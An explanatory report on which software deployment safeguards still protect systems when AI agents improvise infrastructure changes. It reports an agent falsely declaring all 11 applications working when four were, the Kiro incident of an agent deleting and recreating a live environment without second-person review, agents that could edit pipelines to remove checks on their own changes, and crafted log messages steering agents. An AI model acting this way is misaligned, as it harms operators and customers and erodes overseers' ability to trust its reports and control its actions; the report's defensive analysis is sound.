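# Which software deployment safeguards still work when AI agents improvise infrastructure changes

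## What release engineering assumes and how an improvising agent differs

Release engineering is the set of processes that move software and configuration from a repository, where a team keeps every version of its files, into production, the live system that customers use. Deployment, the act of putting a new version into production, is risky. Most incidents at Google start with a push of new software or settings, according to *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's workbook on running large services reliably. The safeguards therefore focus on the change itself. Colleagues review it, automated tests check it, and the team releases it to a small part of the system first, keeping an earlier version ready in case it fails.

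AI agents have begun to change production systems. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offer agents that operate and troubleshoot cloud systems (Li, Liu et al., 2026, *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*). An improvising agent chooses and carries out infrastructure actions at runtime, without a script or plan fixed beforehand. It may respond to a fault by composing a command that nobody has run on that system before and running it once. Such a one-off change has no earlier or parallel run to learn from. How much protection each release engineering safeguard still gives depends on what it assumes about the change.

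### Settings, servers and the commands that alter them

Configuration is the settings that a program reads when it starts or while it runs, such as the address of a database or the number of times to retry a failed request. A bad setting can bring down a service even when the program's code hasn't changed. Google keeps configuration in its main source repository and requires a strict review of changes to it, according to *Release Engineering*, a chapter of an earlier Google book. The settings in use can still differ from the file in the repository, because with some methods a running job doesn't pick up new values until it updates.

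Infrastructure means the servers, networks and storage that software runs on, and the permissions that govern them. A company that rents these from a cloud provider manages them by sending requests to an infrastructure API, an interface where one command can create or delete servers and storage. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, compare these requests to the system calls of an operating system. In their account, some requests read the state of a resource, others create, update or destroy one, and anything a customer can do in the cloud is some sequence of these requests.

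Engineers usually type commands in a terminal, click through a web portal, call a programming library, or write infrastructure-as-code instead of writing the raw requests themselves. An infrastructure-as-code file declares the state they want, and a tool works out the requests needed to reach it. A short command or edit can have a large effect. For example, changing a virtual machine from the "standard" type to the cheaper "spot" type requires editing only one attribute in the file, but the tool makes the change by destroying the machine and building another.

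According to Li and colleagues, the caller knows the intent behind a request but not whether the shared system can bear it, and the provider, which sees the shared system, does not know the intent. The provider receives only individual requests, so if the credentials allow both, a deletion from a tested release pipeline looks the same at the API as one an agent thought up ten seconds ago.

### An ordinary release, in order

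At Google a release begins with code review, in which a developer's colleague has to approve nearly every change before it enters the repository. A test system then runs small automated checks, called unit tests, each time a change arrives.

Google's release system, Rapid, creates a branch from one numbered revision of the repository, so Google knows exactly what a release contains. Rapid compiles the branch and runs the unit tests again on the code that will ship. Further tests check the packaged result as a whole in a separate environment. Each package carries a unique version identifier and a signature. The system also logs every step and reports all changes since the last release, so the engineers on duty can look up what changed if something breaks later.

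The team then runs a canary, a partial and time-limited deployment of the change, and compares it with the unchanged part of the system, the control group. No test environment matches production exactly, so some defects show up only under real traffic. In Google's example, if a faulty version fails 20% of its requests and the canary receives 5% of the traffic, about 1% of all requests fail, instead of the 20% that would fail if the version were deployed everywhere at once.

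The pipeline pauses and rolls the system back to an earlier version if the canary does clearly worse than the control group, and widens the rollout if the canary looks healthy. For a large public service, the rollout can start with one cluster (a group of machines under common management) and expand exponentially until every cluster has the new version. For sensitive infrastructure, Google may stretch the rollout over several days and alternate between regions. If no rollback is available, engineers have to find the defect, write a patch and deploy it while customers wait.

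Amazon divides much the same process into four phases (source, build, test and production), according to InfoQ's *Clare Liguori on Automating Safe and “Hands-Off” Deployments at AWS*, a podcast with an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. AWS's *Deploy changes with automation* likewise advises customers to test extensively before production, stagger deployments and roll back automatically. It advises against manual changes and emergency workflows that skip steps, among other practices.

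Five principles from Google's workbook underlie these steps. Builds should be reproducible, so that the same inputs give the same output this week as last week. Building, testing and deploying should all be automated. Each deployment should be small and self-contained, because a small change is easier to roll back and leaves fewer possible causes to check when something fails. In the earlier book, the aim is for releases to be repeatable and not "unique snowflakes".

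The principle that computers should deploy software is useful because release automation is itself code, which people review, keep under version control and run the same way every time. An improvising agent is a computer program, so it literally satisfies the principle, but it composes its commands on the spot. It offers speed without that consistency, and in this respect it resembles the engineer typing into a live server whom the principle was meant to replace.

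### What the steps take for granted

An ordinary release meets four assumptions so easily that engineers seldom need to spell them out.

- The change is known beforehand. Its exact content exists before it reaches production, so tests can run on that content and a report can list it.
- Someone can review it. The change sits still, in a form that a person can read, for as long as the reader needs.
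- The same change goes to many similar machines. A few can receive it while the rest serve as the control group.
- A known earlier version exists. A rollback has somewhere definite to go.

Engineers have always made emergency repairs that did not meet one or more of these conditions, which is presumably why AWS warns against such repairs. An improvising agent routinely works this way.

### The agent's loop

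In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI in the running of online services, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from earlier automation by their use of a loop. A fixed pipeline follows the same path for every incident, whereas an agent chooses an observation or action based on the evidence so far, then uses the result to choose the next one. Formally, they treat each decision as a draw from a policy that depends on the candidate causes, past observations, a map of service dependencies, stored knowledge, the available tools and the agent's permissions. The agent may decide to run a query or test, take an action, ask a human for help or stop.

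Microsoft sells a product built this way for its Azure cloud. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* contrasts the agent with scripts, which run the same action whatever the context. The agent may respond to the same symptom by restarting a service in one case and adding capacity in another. Within the permissions its owner grants, the agent can run almost any command an Azure engineer could, though Microsoft blocks deletions and commands that touch stored credentials. In Microsoft's example, an alert reports that a service is using 94% of its memory. The agent checks how memory use has risen, looks for recent deployments and finds none, and recalls that a restart helped in January. It proposes another restart and, after approval, confirms that memory use has fallen to 42%.

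Each turn of the loop puts pressure on a different assumption.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, a coding tool. Of its tool calls, 96.9% are read-only. These calls are harmless in themselves, but each result determines the next query, so nobody can write down the repair until the investigation is finished. This breaks the assumption that the change is known beforehand. A team can still test the agent in advance, but not the specific commands it will come up with during an incident.

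When the agent chooses the command, the loss is more severe, because it can choose differently on two nights with the same evidence. There is also less time for review, since a person can read the command only between the agent choosing it and running it. Settings determine whether that gap lasts an hour or a millisecond. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two modes. In Review mode, the default for incidents, a person approves or denies each action; in Autonomous mode, the agent acts immediately and reports afterwards. Amazon is more cautious. Its agent, which AWS now calls Ops Agent, proposes the exact operation, its target and the steps for undoing it, and runs nothing without approval. According to AWS's *What's new*, the agent has been able to take such actions only since 25 August 2026, and those that create or modify resources are off by default. The assumption that someone can review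 the change therefore fails completely only in autonomous operation; with an approval step it still holds, although the reviewer is under time pressure.

The assumption of many similar machines usually doesn't hold when an agent runs a command, because the agent is repairing one particular database or network rule in its current state. Often no other database or rule is in the same state, and when one is, the agent has no reason to repair it unless it is also failing.

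An improvising agent loses the known earlier version when it observes the system again to check its work. The system now includes the agent's own changes, and the agent chooses its next command based on what it sees. After five such rounds, the starting point may exist in no repository, and people or other agents may have changed the same resources in the meantime. Li and colleagues give an example in which one agent's goal is to destroy a virtual machine permanently, while another's is to destroy it and build a replacement. Depending on whose request arrives first, the machine ends up gone or running, and one agent's goal is not met. In some incidents, the earlier state would not help even if someone had recorded it. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for infrastructure agents, uses the term *redesign after an incident* for tasks in which restoring the earlier state is insufficient and the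 agent has to change part of the architecture.

It is hard to say how many agents work like this today. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and found 14 that only advise, six that investigate without changing anything and two that can change the system they operate, both within narrow limits. They classified each system by the behaviour that researchers had evaluated, and their literature search closed in August 2026, so their count probably understates what customers can now switch on. Microsoft's range of commands is much wider than "narrow limits" suggests.

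### Agents that only write code

Much of the AI work on infrastructure breaks none of the four assumptions. A coding agent that edits infrastructure-as-code usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that waits for a maintainer to accept or reject it. A person can read the change before it is deployed, and the project's tests, canary and rollback, if it has them, apply as they would to a human's change. Maintainers also seem to scrutinize agents' work. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), a study of pull requests on GitHub, found that the acceptance rate for agents' changes was 8.4 percentage points lower than for humans' changes in the same repository, after adjusting for the type of change.

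The relevant distinction is whether a change reaches production directly or through the team's normal process, and one product can use both routes. Microsoft's agent can restart a service itself, or it can file a work item and leave the repair to the team's process. AWS's *Automate the entire deployment process* says that humans should have no access to the environments the pipeline deploys to, because they make errors and act inconsistently. Those reasons also apply to an improvising agent with write permissions.

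### A shop's order service

From here on, this report uses one invented incident as its example. An online shop runs its order service as 20 identical copies that share the incoming traffic. One night new orders start to fail because the service has used up its storage quota, the limit on how much disk space it may use. The agent on duty may not know this, because, as Li and colleagues point out, the caller of a failed cloud request often has to guess whether it ran into an exhausted quota, a hidden dependency, an outdated view of the system or a conflict with someone else's operation. The agent considers four actions.

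The agent could restart one of the 20 copies to try to clear temporary files. It could change a setting that all the copies read, such as how much detail they write to their logs. It could delete a storage volume that it judges to be unused, which would free space immediately. It could also resend the payment requests that the failure delayed to an outside payment company.

| Action | Can the agent try part of it first? | Can the shop undo it? | Where does the effect land? |
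|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one copy | Yes, one of 20 | Little to undo if the copies are interchangeable, though work held in memory is lost | Inside the shop |
| Change the shared setting | No, every copy reads the same value | Yes, by writing back the old value | Inside the shop |
| Delete the volume | No | No, unless a copy of the data exists | Inside the shop |
| Resend the payment requests | Yes, one request at a time | No; a refund offsets a charge without erasing it | Outside, at the payment company and its customers' banks |

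## Reviewing changes that are composed during the work

Code review, the first safeguard in an ordinary release, relies on a fixed text of the change, time to read it, and a reviewer who did not write it. An approval covers only the version the reviewer saw, so the text has to stay fixed. A separate reviewer matters because authors tend to miss their own mistakes.

AI agents have the same weakness. Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, had an agent build and start 11 open-source applications from their source code. When the agent decided whether it had finished, it declared success every time, but only four applications worked in an outside test. When a separate agent wrote the health checks and judged the result, all 11 worked. The average run took 107 minutes instead of 46, presumably in part because the first agent now had to finish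 the job.

When an agent improvises a change, there is no obvious point for someone else to review it, so the team has to create one. The team can have a person approve each action, approve limits in advance, require the agent to send its change through the ordinary pipeline, or review the work afterwards.

### A person approves each action

The simplest arrangement stops the agent before every command until someone approves it. AWS explains how to build this with Step Functions, its service for running tasks in sequence. The workflow issues a token and pauses. A separate approval program shows the decision to a reviewer and returns the token with a yes or no. That program holds the credentials for restarting the workflow, so an agent without access to them cannot skip the pause.

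An ordinary code review can wait a few hours, but waiting for approval during an outage prolongs the disruption for customers. An improvising agent needs approval several times because each command depends on the result of the last. If the engineer on duty takes four minutes to approve each command and the repair needs five, orders fail for 20 minutes longer. The system also keeps changing, so a command that was right when the agent proposed it may be wrong by the time the engineer approves it. The agent should therefore check that the fault is still there just before acting.

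The reviewer also has less information than the agent. An engineer who gets a request at 3 a.m. sees a command and a short explanation. The evidence is in dozens of earlier queries, and the agent chose which of them to mention. Reading them all would take nearly as long as investigating the fault from scratch. Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026), in *From Assistance to Agency*, warn that reviewers may trust an agent's output more than it deserves.

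In one outage at Amazon's online store in early 2026, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer could have rejected the advice, but probably had no better information at hand than the tool did.

Reviewers may also approve changes out of habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic acknowledges that most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

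In a test with dangerous commands, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to an account of Anthropic's figures on the website Hyrax. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. A classifier, which judged each command automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands, and its success rate did not fall as the session went on.

Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing the prompts with the classifier. The results come from a coding tool, where prompts arrive all day, and an engineer who gets two requests in a night, both about a production database, may well read them more carefully. Still, the testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

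Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it offers them. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve single commands by reflex. That may be right, although people also reject plans because they wanted something else. A plan at least gives the reviewer the purpose and order of the steps. But an improvising agent's plan may be out of date after the second command, so an approval should lapse as soon as the agent departs from the plan.

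Some companies that sell agents now doubt that constant human approval works. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard" (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*). But Amazon's Ops Agent asks for approval before it changes anything. The two positions are compatible if the requests are rare enough for people to keep reading them.

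### People approve limits in advance

Permissions and policy checks let people do the review before the work begins. A permission states which operations an account may carry out on which resources. A policy check is a program that compares a proposed request or file with written rules, for example that nobody may delete a production database or open one to the public internet. People can write these rules weeks ahead and have colleagues review them like any other code. The colleagues have a fixed text and time to read it, but they review only the rules, and nobody reads the change itself.

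Such rules are good at catching actions that are wrong in every situation. If the check sits outside the agent, it works as well on the thousandth request as on the first, and a plausible explanation from the agent doesn't affect it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, defines each level of autonomy by the tools an agent may read with, the tools it may change things with, and the gates it cannot bypass. It also separates proposing from executing, so that an agent can draft a new configuration without being able to apply it. An instruction telling the agent to leave production alone is not a gate in this sense, because only the agent's own compliance enforces it.

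Some checks cover more than a single request. Network engineers have programs that calculate, before a change is made, whether it would cut one part of a network off from another or break a stated policy. Bilal and colleagues point out that even a correct new configuration can cause trouble during rollout, when only some devices have it.

A permitted action can still be wrong, because the harm often depends on facts that the rule doesn't cover. Suppose the shop lets its agent delete storage volumes that no machine is using. The agent could then delete the volume that holds the shop's accounts, because the accounting job attaches it only on Sundays and it is unused tonight. Or suppose the agent may restart any copy of the order service. Each restart is harmless on its own, but 20 within a minute take the whole service down. A cap on restarts would prevent that, but only if someone thought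 of it beforehand.

Attackers can exploit the same gap. Barnes and colleagues note that a crafted log message or error output could steer an agent toward a repair its owners don't want. If the resulting command is on the permitted list, the policy check allows it.

AOI, a research system by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, puts the limits into the structure of the agent. It divides the work among four components, each with its own permissions:

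- The Observer plans the investigation and decides what to do next, but never touches the running system.
- The Probe runs commands that only read, such as listing resources or fetching logs.
- The Executor can make changes. Every command it issues has to pass a whitelist, a list of permitted commands, and AOI records all its actions for later audit. It can also ask for one more round of reading before it acts.
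- The Compressor shortens the raw output for the Observer, which sees nothing else of the system.

On AIOpsLab, a benchmark of simulated cloud faults, AOI solved 66.3% of 86 tasks within five attempts, compared with 41.9% for the best earlier system. The separation evidently doesn't severely limit the agent. But the comparison can't show that separation caused the gain, because AOI also has its own memory and its own way of compressing evidence. The comparison also doesn't measure how many harmful commands the separation stopped.

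A production system rarely allows five attempts. With one attempt at each of 63 tasks involving unfamiliar faults, a small model that the team had trained for the Observer's role solved 42.9%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 41.3%. Newer models would probably do better, but a repair based on a wrong diagnosis can consist entirely of whitelisted commands. In AOI, the Observer also decides whether to call the Executor, so no outside reviewer checks the diagnosis before the Executor acts on it.

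If reading needs no approval, a human reviewer overseeing an agent like Somarouthu's has to judge only about one call in 32, which partly relieves approval fatigue.

It is hard to say how well such limits work on agents with real power to change things. Bilal and colleagues surveyed 185 records and found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose. The evidence becomes much less complete as agents move towards changing configurations and acting on their own. Bilal and colleagues also warn that a network checker's long record with human engineers does not show that it works with an AI agent.

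### The agent writes a file and waits

An agent can restore most of the safeguards lost to improvisation by writing its change as a file and submitting it as a pull request. The change then goes through the same review, tests and staged release as any other. How the agent arrived at it no longer matters much, just as it doesn't matter how many attempts a human colleague needed to write a patch.

Barnes and colleagues looked at research prototypes and commercial platforms for continuous integration and continuous deployment (CI/CD), the automated building, testing and releasing of software. They distinguish the *data plane*, where an agent writes a patch or reruns a test, from the *control plane*, which covers the pipeline's own configuration, approval gates and rollback thresholds. In the publicly documented systems they examined, agents work on the data plane and may not alter the control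 plane without human approval, an arrangement they call "bounded autonomy".

The finding is based on selected examples and partly on vendors' documentation. It also concerns agents that run inside the pipeline, whereas Microsoft's operations agent, which can restart a live service when in Autonomous mode, works outside it.

Bounded autonomy is vulnerable because it relies entirely on the pipeline for safety. None of the systems that Barnes and colleagues reviewed has built-in safety constraints that would hold without the surrounding pull requests, permissions and policy gates, so an agent that can edit the pipeline can remove the checks on its own changes. The paper describes how this could happen gradually. A team first lets the agent write patches, later lets it fix a broken workflow file, and then lets it adjust a deployment threshold. Each step looks reasonable at the time. Files that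 define the pipeline therefore need stricter review than the files that pass through it.

Review, tests and a staged rollout can delay a repair by anywhere from under an hour to several days, and the shop takes no orders in the meantime. Reviewers may also have more work than before, since Anthropic reports that its team and enterprise customers who use Claude Code's auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. In many outages, the agent can make a small temporary repair directly, within agreed limits, and send the lasting one through the pipeline. Some actions don't fit the pipeline well. A restart, for example, changes no files, so there is nothing to put in a pull request unless somebody first writes the action as a script.

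The Self-Defining Operator (SDO), which Li, Anderson and colleagues built at the University of Washington, writes such scripts as it works. It maintains applications that run on Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many machines. When a fault is new, SDO investigates freely. Once the application is healthy again, it commits the repair to the repository as a change to the source and distils the session into two more files.

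A playbook holds instructions for recognising and repairing a fault, together with the scripts that proved useful. It uses placeholders instead of specific service names, so it also works for the same fault elsewhere. A detector is a short ordinary program that watches for the fault and needs no language model to run. A typical detector looks for services that refer to a configuration file that doesn't exist. When it finds one, it passes the names of the service and the missing file to the matching playbook. The agent confirms that the file is missing before making the repair.

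SDO was tested on a stream of 200 incidents generated from the 90 faults of an existing benchmark. On recurring faults, the saved material cut the time to resolution by 52%. Over the whole stream, SDO both diagnosed and repaired 65.4% of incidents, against 62.7% for the same agent without memory, so it gained much more in speed than in correctness. An agent that instead searched raw records of its earlier incidents diagnosed and repaired only 31.8%, partly because it tended to settle on the first record that looked relevant.

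Because SDO saves each repair as a script, an engineer can read it before the next incident and correct or discard it. A one-off change then becomes a known procedure with a record of results. SDO doesn't require this review, however. Its automatic checks reject a detector that does not compile or that names a missing playbook, but they don't test whether the repair is wise. A team that wants a second person to review repairs would have to require a pull request for every new playbook. Otherwise, a mistaken repair that happened to clear the alarm could run again each time the detector fires. Even then, the first occurrence of any fault still gets an improvised repair that nobody has reviewed.

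### Review after the event

Many organisations let engineers deploy improvised repairs, called *emergency changes*, during an outage before they are reviewed. Afterwards the team holds a postmortem to examine what failed and how people responded, and turns the lessons into new tests, alarms or written procedures. Amazon has run such a process, Correction of Error, for more than two decades.

Several circumstances made this tolerable. Emergencies were rare enough for a team to discuss each one. The person at the keyboard usually knew the system, had seen similar failures and typed slowly enough to notice anything odd. Colleagues were often watching. Experience also helped a lot. An engineer who had once deleted the wrong volume was unlikely to do it again, and Li, Anderson and colleagues cite a Google estimate that a good playbook cuts the average repair time to about a third.

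Little of this carries over to an agent automatically. An agent may improvise on every incident, including those too small to page anyone, so it can make more changes than people have time to review. It can also issue several commands before a person has read the first. Most current agents discard their working context when an incident ends, which is why Li, Anderson and colleagues liken each of them to an engineer hired for a single incident. Such an agent learns nothing from a postmortem unless someone writes the lesson into its instructions, permissions or playbooks.

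An agent's explanation of a command may not describe what led to it. Colleagues can question an agent about a decision, as they can an engineer, but the agent composes its explanation afterwards.

Agents are easier to review than people in one respect, because a complete log of their queries and commands is easy to keep, whereas engineers seldom remember everything they typed in the middle of the night. A team could read every log that involved a deletion and a random sample of the rest. These reviews help with the next incident, but they protect the shop from the current one only if the damage is small or somebody can still repair it.

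### The Kiro outage of December 2025

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, went down in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) dates the outage to around 15 December. The outage was minor, but its cause is still in dispute, and the dispute is largely about review.

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on an interruption to an AWS system, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro decided it was best to delete and rebuild the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them and gave them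 the same permissions. The change went ahead without approval from a second person, which AWS normally required.

The newspaper also described a second outage involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon rejected the story in a published reply, attributing the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and saying that any developer tool, with or without AI, or any manual action could have caused the same problem. It added that no customer had inquired about the outage and that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions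 than expected". Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but users can configure which actions it may take. Amazon's statements do not make clear whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned off the authorisation request.

If the Financial Times is right, AWS required a second person to review changes, but engineers working through an agent bypassed that rule because the agent was treated as part of the engineer. A reviewer would have had very little to read, and even a hurried one might have questioned a proposal to delete a live environment.

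Amazon blames the limits that people set in advance. This is convincing as far as it goes, because a narrower role would have blocked the deletion, whoever or whatever attempted it, and an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. But companies often give engineers broad permissions because they rely on the engineers' judgement to avoid harmful actions that the permissions allow. Most engineers would hesitate to delete a running customer service in order to repair it, but an agent with the same role may not. So even if Amazon's account is right, a role that engineers have used safely for years needs a fresh review before an agent uses it.

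Both accounts lead to the same remedy. Amazon later added safeguards that include "mandatory peer review for production access". This could mean that a colleague must approve each change to production, which would restore review by a second person. It could also mean that the colleague approves only the engineer's access. In that case the review would end before the agent composed its first command, and it would work as a limit set in advance.

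A second dispute followed in March 2026 over Amazon's retail website, which had four high-severity incidents in one week. According to Financial Times reporting recounted in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting that was to discuss it. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote to staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the store. The temporary rules cover roughly 335 systems, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

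Whether Amazon also tightened its rules for AI-assisted work is disputed. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026), and in its own correction it said that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI, that only one of the incidents (the one with the outdated wiki) involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. The peer review at AWS is therefore the only lasting change in approval rules that Amazon confirms.

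Any rule of this kind needs reviewers. Amazon had set a goal of having 80% of its developers use Kiro every week, and it laid off about 30,000 corporate employees between October 2025 and January 2026. A company that produces more changes with fewer staff will find it harder to review each one carefully, although many of those laid off were managers who may never have reviewed a change.

### The order service at 3 a.m.

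The four actions open to the shop's agent call for different kinds of review.

| Action | A person approves it | A rule decides | The pipeline carries it | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one copy | Costs minutes and adds little | Allow one copy at a time, with a nightly cap | There is no file to review | Enough |
| Change the shared setting | Works well, since the old and new values fit on one line | Allow only values within a set range | A good fit if the shop can wait | Risky, since all 20 copies change together |
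| Delete the volume | Works only if the reviewer finds out who uses it | Forbid | Gives the volume's owner time to object | Too late |
| Resend the payment requests | Works only if the reviewer knows which payments went through | Cap the number and the total amount | Possible, with a script | Too late for customers who have paid twice |

A rule can permit the restart without waking anyone. The agent should ask the engineer on duty before changing the logging setting, and the engineer can judge a change from detailed to brief logging in a few seconds. Afterwards the agent should submit the same change as a pull request. Otherwise the next ordinary release may restore the old value from the repository, and the disk will fill up again.

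The deletion looks just as simple on the engineer's screen, which makes it more dangerous. The agent would describe the volume as unused in its request, and the engineer would have little other evidence. A policy check should refuse the deletion during the night, whatever reason the agent gives, and leave the decision to the volume's owner in the morning.

The payments need work before any incident. A failed request doesn't prove that the customer wasn't charged, since the payment company may have taken the money and only its response was lost. The shop's developers could write a script that checks each order with the payment company and resends only the requests that never arrived, then put it through ordinary code review. On the night of the incident, the agent would choose the orders and propose running the script, and the engineer would have to check only the time range and the number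 of orders.

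## Trying a change on a copy before making it

In a rehearsal, the agent runs a change somewhere other than production and looks at the result, whereas a reviewer predicts the result from reading the change. Rehearsal is the obvious first candidate to replace the canary for a one-off change, because it needs only one copy of the system being repaired, not a fleet of similar machines. Rehearsals range from printing a forecast of the change's effects to running it in a duplicate of the whole environment. More realistic rehearsals catch more faults but take longer to prepare, which matters while orders are failing.

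### Dry runs

A dry run takes the actual command or file and reports what it would change, without making the change. An infrastructure-as-code tool such as Terraform compares the state declared in the file with the state it knows about and lists the operations needed to reach the declared state. If a one-word edit switches a virtual machine from "standard" to "spot", the list would include deleting the existing machine, which the edit itself doesn't show.

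The forecast can only reflect the information the tool has. Li and colleagues point out that such a tool has access only to the state inside its own workflow and misses changes that other workflows are making at the same time. It also can't predict every reason the provider might reject the real request. Since a dry run executes nothing, it can't show whether the service recovers, so a dry run of a restart shows little more than that the machine will restart.

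### Simulated and emulated clouds

A cloud emulator is a program that runs on a developer's machine and answers the same requests as a cloud service. An agent can send it the actual commands, see which ones it accepts and inspect the resulting state.

In *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, Mazhar, Alam and colleagues (2025) sent identical calls to five Microsoft and Amazon storage and database services and to two popular emulators of them. Of 255 APIs, 94 (37%) behaved differently, including 37 that the emulators' developers had certified as fully supported. The researchers also ran the test suites of ten open-source projects on the emulators and on the real cloud. Results differed in 100 tests, 96 of which passed on the emulator and failed on the real cloud. Most of the differences would therefore give developers false confidence, though one project accounts for 79 of the 96, so the rate for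 a typical project is much lower.

Some of the differences would disrupt an agent's repair. Azure deletes a storage container in the background and doesn't allow a new one with the same name until the deletion finishes, whereas the emulator deletes it instantly. A repair that deletes and recreates a container would therefore work in rehearsal but stall in production, with the old container already gone. The emulators also often accepted requests that the cloud would reject as unauthorised. When asked to restore a deleted container, both the emulator and Azure reported success, but the emulator had created an empty one.

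Many services have no emulator. *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that LocalStack, the most mature emulator for Amazon's cloud, covers 95 of more than 240 services. The paper proposes having a language model read the provider's documentation and describe each resource as a state machine, a list of the states it can be in and the calls that move it between them. The prototype covered all 45 calls of a firewall service, while an existing emulator handles five. It matched the real cloud in 11 of 12 test sequences, compared with 3 of 12 when the same model wrote emulator code directly. Twelve sequences are too few to show how faithful the prototype is, but the approach could close coverage gaps fairly quickly.

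Emulators also usually leave out the effects of load. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) notes that Moto, the emulator behind LocalStack, doesn't model the real services' delays or throttling (limits on how fast a customer may send requests).

GuardedAct, a system described in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026), simulates load instead. It replaces each service with a stub, a small stand-in program, and connects the stubs the way the services are connected in production. The stubs replay the last five minutes of measurements while GuardedAct applies the proposed action to one stub. A simulator then calculates how delays, errors and throughput change in the other services over the next 60 simulated seconds. This should suit actions whose harm spreads quickly, such as restarting all 20 copies of the order service at once, but it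 would miss slower problems, such as a disk that takes an hour to fill.

A team can avoid most of these errors by rehearsing in a separate test account on the real cloud. Mazhar and colleagues paid $74.50 to run one project's storage tests 500 times, or about 15 cents per run of more than 120,000 calls, so the common objection about cost doesn't always hold. Large machines cost more and take time to start. The test account would still lack the shop's data and its nearly exhausted quota unless someone reproduced them.

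### Branches of a database

A database branch is a writable copy that shares all unchanged data with the original and stores only the differences. An agent can create a branch, run a statement on it, count the rows that changed and then delete it. The agent can also use branches to find which of 1,000 recorded transactions corrupted an order. It can replay the first 500 on a branch, check for the corruption and keep halving the range, which takes about ten branches.

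*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of branching on five workloads that imitate agents. No system completed all five within two hours. Neon and Dolt, the two most capable products, had opposite weaknesses. Neon gives every branch its own computing instance, so queries run fast, but it took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch, and its cloud service allowed only 20 live branches. Dolt creates branches almost instantly, but its reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated.

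These results are less serious for incident repair than they look, because the hardest workloads call for up to 1,000 branches and an agent checking one repair needs only a handful. Neon and Dolt both completed the workload that imitates the search for a faulty transaction. The time to create a branch matters more, and *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that many systems took seconds or minutes. That is tolerable if the alternative is waiting for an engineer. Newer systems may also remove the limit on the number of branches. In a test with 1,000 agents that each forked a database, *Git4Data* (2026) found that the forks added almost no load and that the shared processors and disks became the bottleneck.

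Running a statement on a branch shows what it does to the data, but not how the applications that use the data will react. A statement that takes two seconds on a quiet branch may block hundreds of customers in production while it holds a lock. The agent also has to work out how to bring the result back to production. Ang and colleagues assumed that nobody else uses the database during the work, but a live shop keeps taking new orders. Replacing production with the branch would lose those orders, so the agent has to run the statement again on data that has since changed.

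### A full copy with copied traffic

The most realistic rehearsal uses a copy of the machines, settings and data. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) explains how to build such a copy, called a digital twin, by taking snapshots of the affected components and starting them in a private cloud. In *MirrorNet*, Miao, Wang and colleagues describe a twin that Tencent engineers built of a wide-area network, which connects distant sites. Running a full second instance of a system takes about twice the resources of running one, as Google notes about a deployment method that keeps a second instance on standby.

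*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a workflow, proposed by Yang and others, in which an agent first explores a replica and then carries out only the verified steps in production. This also makes review easier, because the failed attempts stay in the replica and an engineer can read a fixed list of commands before any of them runs in production.

A copy without customers shows little about how a busy system behaves, so it needs traffic. Artificial traffic can exercise most of a program's code, but Google's workbook warns that it reproduces the system's state poorly. A real shop has half-finished purchases and caches filled by earlier visitors, and the same request can succeed or fail depending on them. Artificial traffic can also be dangerous, as in the workbook's example of a load test on a billing system that contacts credit card providers, which start charging real customers.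 Engineers can leave the dangerous parts out of the test, but those parts then go untested.

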